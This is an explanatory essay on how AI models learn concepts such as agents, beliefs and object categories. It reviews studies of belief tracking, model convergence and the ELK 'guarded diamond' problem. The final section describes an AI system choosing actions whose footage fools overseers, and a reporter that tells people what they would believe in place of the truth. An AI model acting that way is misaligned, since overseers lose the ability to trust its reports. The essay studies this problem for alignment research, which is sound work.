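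Li and colleagues also added a test of belief. An agent regularly fetches an object from one of two rooms, and then a second agent moves the object to the other room. The first agent should go to the new room if it saw the move and to the old room if it didn't. The model was right 97.5% of the time when the agent had seen the move and 2.4% of the time when it hadn't. A model that always predicted that the agent would go to the object's current room would score 100% and 0%. The model's predictions therefore depended on where the object was rather than on what the agent could have known, much like the spoken answers of most children under four. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned that walls block an agent's view.

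### Hands and gaze from one starting cue

The frame predictors penalized errors in every pixel equally. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) instead gave a learner a crude cue about what to attend to. The study used about 65 minutes of video of people walking around and handling things. Its program looked for "mover" events, which occur when something moves into a small square of the picture and leaves it looking different. A hand that picks up a cup does this, but a hand that waves in front of the cup doesn't. The program can detect these events without a concept of a hand, a person or even an object.

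About 65% of the regions the program picked out this way contained hands. Three other ways of choosing regions, including one that favoured whatever was visually striking, found hands less than 2% of the time.

The program used these regions to train a hand detector. At first, 97% of the detector's detections were correct, but it found only 2% of the hands, mostly ones that were grasping something. The program then followed each detected hand for up to two seconds to collect examples of other hand shapes, and learned where hands tend to be relative to the face and shoulders. When it recognized a hand by either shape or body position, it used that hand to learn a new example of the other. After three rounds, the detector did nearly as well as one trained on human labels.

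The program learned to judge gaze direction from the same cue, mover events. People usually look at a thing as they reach for it, so at each event the program stored the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. For a new face, it averaged the directions stored with the ten most similar faces, and its accuracy was close to that of humans. It needed a ready-made face detector, which is perhaps fair in a model of infants, since newborns already turn towards faces.

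This is a very small piece of innate learning machinery, and engineers could add it to a predictive model, just as they could add a newborn's bias towards faces. The failure of the alternatives is less informative because they were methods from 2012, and today's video models may be able to learn about hands without the cue.

If children learn about gaze this way, they need to see the relevant details early. Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, tested Ethiopian children who had had dense cataracts since infancy and surgery at an average age of about 11. Before surgery, their vision was good enough to see which way a head was turned but not which way the eyes pointed. Afterwards, it was good enough for both. In the experiment, a face on a screen turned or moved its eyes, and the child then touched a balloon that appeared on one side. The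 children were 60 milliseconds faster when the head had turned towards the balloon than when it had turned away. When only the eyes moved, the difference was 1.5 milliseconds, indistinguishable from zero. Sighted children responded to both cues, even with blurred pictures, and so did children whose cataracts had been removed in infancy.

That fits the idea that the cue has to take effect early, but it doesn't establish that mover events are the cue. The late-treated children also looked at eyes less, and after ten years of relying on heads, they may have had little reason to change.

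### Telling a network what is animate

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding in AI Models*, tested whether having the concept of an animate thing helps a network predict what will happen. In their simple picture sequences, an actor goes to one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the network predicts whether the actor will go left or right next. Animate actors, such as people and animals, always follow the object they first went to, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, always repeat their path. Two networks received the same scenes, but for one, the description of each actor included the label "animate" or "non-animate". The label came with no explanation, so the network had to learn what it implied.

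With 320 training examples, the network with the label reached 100% accuracy, and the one without it reached about 80%. Four times as much data raised the second network's accuracy only to 87%. In a longer version of the task with entirely new actors, the scores were 100% and 65%. Labelling each actor's goal had a similar effect. Networks scored 100% with that label and about 82% without it.

The perfect scores aren't surprising, because the label nearly determines the answer in a world where animate things always behave one way and inanimate things the other. The other network's failure is more interesting. Actors behaved consistently, and a single yes-or-no distinction between them would have eliminated its errors, but it didn't learn that distinction. Evidently, a predictor can fail to learn a category that would greatly improve its predictions, at least from a few hundred examples.

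In a fairer comparison, both networks saw at the outset whether the actor moved by itself. One first learned to classify actors as self-moving or not and then used the result. It was almost always right. The other learned the whole task at once, and its accuracy rose from about 60% to 85% as the training set grew. More data was helping, so a much larger training set might have closed the gap. (It was also a person who decided that self-movement was the thing to learn first.)

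Treger and Ullman then gave a similar task to 200 adults and eight vision-language models. The animate actors were figures such as a girl or a dog, and the inanimate ones were things such as a ball pushed by a pendulum. Converting the published accuracies into how often the adults and each model chose "goes to the same object as before" makes it easier to see which of them treated the two kinds of actor differently.

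| | Animate actor | Inanimate actor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

Four of the eight models did not clearly distinguish animate from inanimate actors. The other four did, including Claude Opus 4.6. It tended to predict a repeated path for every actor, so it looks poor if judged only on the animate ones, but this tendency was much weaker for girls and dogs. All eight models now have successors, so these results probably underestimate what current models can do. However, only the inanimate actors had a pendulum next to them, so a model could have responded to the pendulum rather than to the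 kind of actor.

### Why text rewards tracking beliefs

Suppose a story says that Ana left her keys in a drawer and that her brother moved them to a bowl while she was out. The next sentence begins, "Ana came home and looked for her keys in the". A model that tracks only where things are might give "drawer" a probability of 10%, for a loss of 3.3 bits if that is the next word. If the model also tracks what Ana has seen, it might give "drawer" 90%, which would reduce the loss to 0.15 bits.

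People's beliefs and aims affect the wording of nearly everything they write, though stories about misplaced keys are rare. Someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, and someone selling a car will describe it differently from a disappointed buyer.

However, a model could also predict "drawer" if it had learned only that characters in stories like Ana's usually look in the first place mentioned. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents Ana's belief.

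### Who knows what, inside a language model

Researchers have therefore looked inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment on two fairly small ones, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Simple probes of the models' internal activity could read out both what a story's main character believed and what was actually true, so the models represented the two separately. Pushing the activity along the directions the probes had found changed the models' performance on belief questions, so this information had some effect on their answers.

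Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out more of the mechanism. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" when asked what she believes is in the bottle.

As Llama-3-70B-Instruct processes the story, it tags each character, container and drink as first or second. It stores the tags for Carla and the cup together with the tag for the second drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their tags to find the tag "second drink", then uses that tag to find the word "coffee".

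To check this, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on another story, in which Carla and her cup came first and the cup contained tea. They copied the model's activity at the last position before the answer from this run into its run on the original story. If the activity contained the answer, the output should change to "tea". If it contained only the tag "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Copying activity from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying it from layer 56 onward produced "tea". So the model first determines which drink is the answer and only later retrieves the word.

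When the text adds that one character can see the other, the model forms another tag that links the two. It uses this tag to retrieve what the observed character did and add it to what the observer knows. This step is the most specific to minds. The rest of the mechanism is general and might work equally well for tracking which box has which label. The characters in these stories are also merely ignorant of what they didn't see, and ignorance is easier to represent than a false belief like Ana's.

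Prakash and colleagues' results are also hard to attribute to prediction alone, because their models had been trained to follow instructions as well, and the review reports that instruction training improves belief representations. *Mechanist* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models trained only to predict text, and reports that attention heads involved in reasoning about beliefs emerged gradually during this training. (An attention head is a component that brings information forward from earlier words.) Adjusting these heads improved performance on belief questions by 15.3%, 8.8% and 3.5% in three models of increasing size, while a hint in the prompt improved it by at most 3.1%. Prediction alone can apparently produce some components for reasoning about beliefs, even in models that are tiny by current standards.

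### Small changes to the story

The standard objection is that models have read many versions of the classic belief tests and rely on surface cues. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 slightly altered versions of these tests. In one, a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Anyone looking at the bag would see the popcorn, but the model answered that the character believed it contained chocolate. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still finds that frontier models match people on many belief tests yet are easily misled by simple alterations.

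The swapped drinks are good evidence against the strongest version of this objection. If the model merely associated words with answers, we would have no reason to expect it to answer "beer" when that is wrong for both stories, but the proposed mechanism predicts this answer. Prakash and colleagues also found signs of the same mechanism on a separate set of belief stories.

A failure on an altered story doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant representation. If adjusting a few attention heads improves Pythia's answers, some of what it needed was already inside it. But that would also mean models don't reliably use what they represent, which is a problem for an alignment target such as "report what actually happened" because it has to work in unfamiliar situations. The evidence for the mechanism is similarly limited. Prakash and colleagues analysed 80 stories at a time, all of which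 the model had answered correctly, so their experiments don't show what happens inside the model when it gets one wrong.

### Where does one agent stop?

All these tests decide in advance who the agents are. A predictor has to work that out, and accurate prediction doesn't settle it. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, prove that any two streams of data can be described as the behaviour of two agents responding to each other. Take a town's daily temperature and rainfall. Let one "agent" produce each day's temperature on the basis of everything so far, and let the other produce the rainfall on the basis of everything so far plus that temperature. With suitable rules, the pair will reproduce the statistics of the weather exactly. (An agent in this theorem is just a device with a memory, inputs and outputs. It needn't want anything.)

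As with objects, the need for compactness limits how a model can represent agents. Suppose two devices have ten internal states each, and one of them can take two actions. A single estimate of their joint state can require 10 × 10 × 2 − 1 = 199 numbers, while separate estimates require 10 + 10 × 2 − 2 = 28. Ehrlich and colleagues trained small transformers to predict pairs of such devices and found that the transformers kept separate estimates. Simple probes recovered both almost perfectly. Replacing the estimate for one device moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new estimate.

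This didn't work for every process they tried. Recording the devices' behaviour in less detail could also remove the advantage of separate estimates. Whether a predictor treats two people as two agents may therefore depend on how much detail its data contain about what each person does.

These estimates are sometimes called beliefs, meaning the model's own beliefs about a hidden state, not beliefs it attributes to someone else. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses the word this way and reports that replacing such an estimate inside Qwen3.5-9B shifts the model's predictions to match the new estimate. A good weather model could have this kind of belief about a storm, so finding one doesn't show that a model distinguishes agents from other things.

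### Animals, companies, characters and AI systems

Li and colleagues tested that distinction directly, with one shape that starts moving by itself and another that moves only when a spinner hits it. When the objects swap places, only the self-moving shape should follow its object. Their next-frame predictor scored 40.8% on the self-moving shape and 53.5% on the other, so it showed no sign of having learned the difference. The better vision-language models distinguished girls and dogs from balls, but those are easy cases with familiar pictures, and Treger and Ullman report results for people and animals together.

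Fictional characters show how a model can be right about agents and still have the wrong category for an alignment target. To predict a story about a character named Carla, a model has to keep track of what she knows, even though she doesn't exist. Human readers do this too, but they don't think that writing an unhappy ending can injure her. If a probe finds "has beliefs and goals" inside a language model, it will probably pick out characters along with real people, and a system told to protect whatever the probe picks out would try to protect the characters too.

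People write that a company "believes" or "wants" something, and a model could match this usage in two ways. It could learn when people use such words but predict a company's behaviour the same way it predicts the weather, or it could predict that behaviour with the machinery it uses for people such as Bob and Carla. Asking the model whether a company is an agent won't show which it does, because both kinds of model can predict how people would answer.

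An intervention might show whether a model uses the same mechanism to track what people and companies know. Researchers could write a story in which a firm doesn't know that its rival has cut prices, then copy in the model's internal activity that represents "saw it happen" from a story about a person. If the model now predicts that the firm will respond to the price cut, it is using the same mechanism for both. None of the experiments described here tested this with companies.

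The opposite gap, in which a model has the word but doesn't use the category, may already have turned up in the task with the swapped objects. Claude Opus 4.6 could certainly explain that a girl has goals and a ball doesn't. It still predicted that animate actors would repeat their old path 63% of the time. (It may also have lost track of which object was where, in which case the problem was its eyesight.)

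AI systems are the hardest case because people don't agree on whether they are agents, so there is no shared human boundary to compare a model's judgments with. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single number from a language model's answers and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, this number helped to predict answers to new prompts. By Dennett's standard, that is a reason to treat such models as having beliefs, but it isn't evidence about whether they have feelings or whether one language model would classify another as an agent.

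## Do large models converge with one another, and with people?

The experiments on agents tested for one concept at a time inside one model. Researchers can also compare whole models by checking whether they treat the same things as similar. If models trained on very different data organize things in the same way, that organization may come from the world rather than from any particular model. Researchers can include people in the comparison by asking them which of two things is more like a third.

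### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and kind of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. A photograph of a dog in the snow and the caption "a dog in the snow" are two shadows of the same event. According to the hypothesis, a model of photographs and a model of captions both improve by representing the underlying events, so they become more alike as they get better. The natural abstraction hypothesis is similar, but concerns particular summaries rather than the arrangement of a whole representation.

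Huh and colleagues accept that models that learn from different sources may converge only as far as those sources carry the same information. Touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

Huh and colleagues compared how 78 vision models represented a set of photographs. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented the photographs in similar ways, while the weak ones differed from one another. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. They also cite earlier work in which a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for the pair to describe images well.

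### Five items by hand

Nobody can compare two models' internal numbers directly, because the 40th number in one has nothing to do with the 40th in the other. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. For each item, they find the k closest items in each model and count how many are on both lists. The score is the average share,

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where n is the number of items, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in models A and B.

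Suppose an image model and a text model each place five things along a line. The image model orders them by outline, so it puts a shop mannequin near people. The text model orders them mostly by whether they are alive.

| Item | Position in image model | Position in text model | Two nearest, image model | Two nearest, text model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 0 | child, mannequin | child, dog | 1 |
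| Child | 1 | 1 | adult, mannequin | adult, dog | 1 |
| Mannequin | 3 | 10 | child, adult | wolf, dog | 0 |
| Dog | 7 | 3 | wolf, mannequin | wolf, child | 1 |
| Wolf | 8 | 4 | dog, mannequin | dog, child | 1 |

The models share 4 neighbours out of 10, which gives a score of 0.4. But unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*), where k is the number of neighbours counted for each item and n is the number of items. Here k is 2 and n is 5, so the chance score is 2/4, or 0.5, and these two models score slightly below it.

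With k = 1, the two models look very similar. Both pair the adult with the child and the dog with the wolf, and they disagree only about the mannequin, so their score is 0.8, compared with 0.25 by chance. But only one of them groups the mannequin with the people, a difference that would matter to anyone who wanted to protect people.

Most of the tests on real models used k = 10 and 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, which puts chance at about 0.01.

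### Correcting for chance

A popular alternative is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the similarities between all pairs of items, not just the nearest ones, and gives a score from 0 to 1. For items on a line, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between their positions. The five items score about 0.08, but they would score 0.97 without the mannequin.

Gröger and colleagues found that raw CKA scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. A wider network represents each item with more numbers, which makes accidental matches more likely. Depth also raises the reported scores because researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair tends to have a higher best score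 by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data so that each picture goes with some other picture's caption. They then repeat the whole procedure, including the search over layers, many times. This gives a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where s is the raw score. If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125.

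Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. After the correction, CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while neighbour overlap's stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that mainly measures short distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the models seemed to agree on which things are neighbours but not on how close they are. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

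### Did the correction remove a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself make a trend disappear. As the models in a family get bigger, one layer may spread its items over many more dimensions, which raises the score it would get by chance. That layer then sets the threshold for the whole model, even if the real match is in a different layer.

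For example, suppose the raw score rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.55 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The corrected score falls from 0.375 to 0.25, so the larger model looks less similar after correction.

Something like this happened with the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. In another family, Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, and the correlation barely changed (0.93 to 0.89). When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested.

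This doesn't settle whether models converge globally. Two of the families contained only three sizes of model, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depend on whether researchers clip extreme values. When Shi and colleagues clipped them, as Huh and colleagues had done, the correlation with model size in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. So the trend can reverse even for neighbour overlap, the measure that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction.

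The measured overlap also depends on the number of images. With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 among 256 images to 0.0085 among 16,384. Koepke and colleagues had already found a similar drop and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues answer that adding images makes the test finer. A dog's ten nearest neighbours might include cats and horses among 256 photographs, but could all be dogs among 16,384, so the models would have to agree on which dogs. The overlap expected by chance also falls as the set grows, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. When k grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed roughly stable.

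Even at the higher figure, the models shared fewer than one neighbour in ten. But the language models tested are several generations old, and under the Platonic hypothesis today's much stronger models should agree more.

### Links without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had raised a different objection in September. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If only one survives a correction, the reason could be either its scale or its treatment of distances. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

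In the five-item example, the image model's tree links adult to child, child to mannequin, mannequin to dog, and dog to wolf. The text model's tree links adult to child, child to dog, dog to wolf, and wolf to mannequin. Two of the four links match, so the score is 0.5.

Tree overlap was above chance in all 204 pairings, even after the correction, and generally rose with model size. You et al. then also required the lengths of shared links to agree. Under one setting, where a 10% difference in length cut a link's contribution to about 0.4, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its value and tree overlap kept 35%. As the requirement got stricter, the increase with model size also weakened. They conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, much more than on distances.

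The global part of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that models shared. In the five-item example, both shared links are of this kind.

The table gives the scores for the five items, along with the average score if one model's items were shuffled.

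| Measure | Score | Chance | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | How larger groups fit together |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | How far apart the neighbours are |
| Tree overlap | 0.50 | 0.40 | Whether more than nearest neighbours match |
| CKA | 0.08 | 0.25 | Whether fine distinctions match, since large distances dominate |

### Untrained networks

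Shuffling shows what score to expect when two networks have nothing in common, but not how much of a measured similarity comes from learning. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* by giving 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models. On two measures of similarity, training made the networks less alike. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, compared with 0.864 for untrained networks with random settings, and their neighbour overlap was 0.435, compared with 0.592. All the networks were transformers, and Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity to this shared design.

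A raw similarity score between two language models is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same things. The result is weaker evidence against the claim that similarity grows with ability, because untrained networks don't differ in ability. It also doesn't easily explain why a vision model's arrangement of pictures would match a language model's arrangement of captions, since the two models receive completely different inputs.

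Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on ones that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. The overall result fits poorly with the idea that models become alike by representing reality correctly.

They also trained probes to read from one model's activity whether its answer would be correct. Applied to other models, these probes were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% they would have scored by always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the problems tested, so models can evidently share information that has little effect on their answers.

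### Predicting the same world

Most of these comparisons involve photographs and sentences rather than predictions about what happens next. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested predictors directly in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained networks to predict the next state in five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze or moving a rope. Each predictor received its visual input from a different pretrained vision network, which stayed fixed during training.

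Neighbour overlap between the predictors usually started out lower than between the vision networks, then often rose with training. The predictors generally didn't become more like their own vision networks during training. Learning to predict the same world seems to have brought the predictors closer together, since training should have made little difference if they merely passed on similarities between the vision networks. The similarity didn't keep rising with much longer training.

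The predictor that used ResNet, a convolutional network, remained different from the others, which all used transformers. Perhaps convergence depends on architecture, as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* would suggest. But the ResNet predictor also succeeded in only 26% of attempts at a pushing task, compared with 90% for the best predictor, and the Platonic hypothesis predicts convergence only among capable models.

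In a more practical test, called stitching, the researchers joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another and trained only small adapters to connect them. A combination of predictors that used the vision networks DINOv2 and SigLIP solved 90% of the maze problems and 62% of the problems in which a wall was in the way. Joining the first half of a predictor that used the network MAE to the second half of the DINOv2 predictor reduced these figures to 74% and 2%. Unlike neighbour overlap, stitching tests whether one model can use another's activity. Its weakness is that the trained adapters may do some of the translation between the models.

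### What does a shared state represent?

Suppose a state inside a model is active when the model sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and always be right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) point out that similarity between models can't solve it, because a second model with the same state would match the first perfectly under either interpretation.

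They recommend looking at what the state does for the rest of the system. If a robot fetches a lead whenever the state is active, and this helps with dogs but not with horses, there is some reason to count the state's response to a horse as a mistake. The answer then depends on how the state is used, much as it did with the map of Toronto.

Agreement on similarity also doesn't determine where category boundaries fall, as the study of household containers in three languages showed. Neighbour overlap may not show that one model's categories are finer than another's, because a model with 40 categories of rabbit could give each rabbit the same ten neighbours as a model with only one.

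### Are the shared concepts human?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's concepts with people's in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They used LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only to predict text, as a reverse dictionary. Given a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", it had to answer "moon". After seeing 24 examples, it gave the exact word 89% of the time. They treated the model's internal activity for each description as its representation of the concept.

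Distances between these representations matched people's judgements fairly well. The model's ranking of word pairs by similarity correlated at 0.78 with people's ranking, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Sorting objects by similarity put 91% of them in the broad categories people had chosen, such as animals and food. The representations could also rank things on a scale, such as animals by speed. On 48 of 52 such scales, the correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5, though the model did badly at ranking clothes by age.

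The representations also helped predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects, although the model had learned only from text. They were particularly useful for predicting activity in brain areas that respond to categories such as faces and places.

A harder test used sets of three pictures, from which people had picked the odd one out. The model chose the same picture 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and because people often disagree with one another, no model could score above about 68%. The model's score was a little over halfway between the two. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Its concepts are probably coarser than people's in those respects, since text often doesn't describe exactly what a thing looks like.

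Xu and colleagues also tested 66 other language models and found that the better ones arranged concepts in more similar ways. But they caution that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text. Their results are good evidence that human-like concepts can be read out of a language model, but weaker evidence that the model uses them.

### More abstract tasks

The objects in that study were mostly concrete things with names. In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 trained networks on increasingly abstract visual tasks. They compared the networks with macaques, Tsimane people from the Bolivian Amazon, and adults and children in the United States. Each task was to choose the picture that matched a sample. The match depended on how things looked and what they were in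 the easiest task, and on how regular a shape was or how items related to one another in the others.

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* reports that both the networks' and the macaques' choices moved further from those of human adults as the tasks got more abstract. The networks' internal similarities still shared structure with every human group, so measuring only those similarities would have missed the difference in behaviour. How closely a network matched people also depended on its architecture, size and training method, and on whether its training included language.

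In *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) tested five vision networks on geometry puzzles. Each puzzle had six figures, five of which shared a property such as symmetry, and the task was to find the exception. The best network, a version of ResNet, solved 40% of the puzzles, compared with 17% expected from guessing. It solved 75% of those about Euclidean concepts, such as lines that cross, but only 12.5% of those about transformations, such as rotation. The Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with little formal schooling, also did best on Euclidean concepts (84%) and worst on transformations (35%).

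The paper gives overall human accuracy as 90.7% for the Mundurucu and 62.8% for Western children aged three to six. These figures aren't comparable with the network's 40%, because they equal the share of the 43 concepts on which each group beat chance (39 and 27). The best network's strengths and weaknesses across seven classes of concept correlated with those of the human groups at 0.52 to 0.60. With only seven classes, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

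Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the networks may have trouble with transformations because of their training. Engineers often train vision networks on altered copies of each photograph, such as rotated ones, with the same label, which teaches the networks to ignore the alteration. Their categories are then coarser than people's, because they treat as identical some figures that people can tell apart.

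### What models inherit from people

*Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) reports that bigger and better language models organize concepts more like WikiData, a database of human knowledge. But language models train on text by people who had already divided the world into categories such as dogs, wolves and mannequins. If the models were simply getting better at learning those categories, we would expect the same result, whether or not the world itself favours them.

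A language model can copy human categories from text, so finding that it matches them is weak evidence that the world favours those categories. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a 95% chance of matching if the world favours them and a 90% chance if it doesn't. A match is then only about 1.06 times as likely if the world favours them. For a model with no access to human categories, the chances might be 95% and 20%, which would make a match almost five times as likely.

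Vision models also pick up human categories from their training data. Many learn from labels and others from captions. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' were. Even a model trained without labels or captions usually learns from photographs that people chose to take, often with one nameable thing in the middle.

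The tests have the same bias, because Wikipedia's pictures illustrate subjects that somebody thought worth writing about, and Xu and colleagues' main tests used objects that have names. Models that agree with people about these items may still categorize everything else differently.

A company that only wants its language model to know what a dog is may not care whether the model copied the category from human text or discovered it itself. Copying works about as well wherever that text gives enough guidance. The difference matters for a model trained on video alone, which has no text to copy from, and for cases that nobody has written about.

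### Comparisons with less human input

Comparing a language model with a vision model that learned without words removes part of the problem. MAE, for example, learns by filling in hidden parts of images. If it arranges photographs the way a language model arranges their captions, it can't have copied that arrangement from text. The 204 pairings included models of this kind, and You and colleagues found above-chance neighbour overlap in every one. This is fairly good evidence that the categories in human text partly follow the visible structure of the world. But the overlap was small, and people still chose the photographs.

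The geometry puzzles also partly avoid the problem of direct copying from people. The networks in that study learned from human labels, but a label such as "robin" contains no information about whether lines cross.

The experiment on predictors goes further in one way, because a simulated rope has no caption. But its vision networks had already been trained on images, and SigLIP's training had included language. A cleaner experiment would train each predictor from scratch on the simulation alone, although people would still have designed the simulation.

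Animals also allow comparisons that don't involve text. Networks that learned from a simulated chick's view of its chamber could be compared with real chicks, and neither learned from human labels. Monkeys allow a similar test with harder concepts. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which baboons, macaques, children and adults judged geometric relations in fundamentally the same way. If a network trained on unlabelled video also judged them that way, human text could not explain the agreement. The agreement might still reflect something the network shares with primates, such as learning from light that reaches a lens, but many systems that people want to align will share that too.

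None of these studies makes such a comparison for "person" or "property". For property, researchers can't remove people from the data, because the category exists only in how people behave, but they could remove the words. They could train a model on silent, unlabelled video of people, then test it on two clips with the same movements, one of someone picking up their own bag and one of someone picking up a stranger's. If the model's representation of the second clip were closer to those of other thefts than to those of people collecting their own luggage, it would have learned something about property without the word.

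## Can the human categories be found and used inside a trained model?

Even if a video model has learned something close to the category "person", we still need a way to make an instruction to protect people refer to what the model has learned. Ontology identification means finding a rule that converts a trained model's internal activity into the answer a well-informed person would give about a given human category. People most need this rule in cases they don't understand, where they can't check whether it is right.

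### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that runs a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the footage that will follow. The system uses the predictor to evaluate many sequences, then carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

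Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might lock a thief out, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look equally good in each case. Adding cameras would make the footage harder to fake, but the system would then search for sequences that look good on all of them.

The predictor probably represents the difference. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, it most likely represents that something is in front of the lens. Christiano and colleagues therefore give it a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also be right in complicated ones.

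### Two reporters that fit the same answers

They hope the reporter will be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's inferences into human terms. Suppose the predictor records what is at each point in space, while people think of places such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and looks up which place contains them.

Training might instead produce a human simulator, which ignores most of what the predictor has computed. It uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters' answers side by side, much as this table does.

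| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief can't get in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes it and fools the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

If people label only cases like the open theft and the failed one, both reporters are right every time and get the same score. If a few hidden thefts get into the training set, people will label them wrongly and the simulator will score higher. With 20 such thefts among 10,000 clips, the simulator would match all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,980.

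"The diamond is in the room" and "a person would think the diamond is in the room" are like "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" in that the same observations usually fit both. But unlike with the rabbit pair, a search for good-looking footage will tend to find cases where a person would think the diamond is in the room when it isn't.

### Why a mismatch favours the simulator

When two solutions fit the data equally well, training often finds the simpler one, and engineers can strengthen this tendency by penalizing complexity. This seems to favor the translator, which only has to specify where the predictor stores the facts about diamonds, whereas the simulator has to include a model of how people interpret footage.

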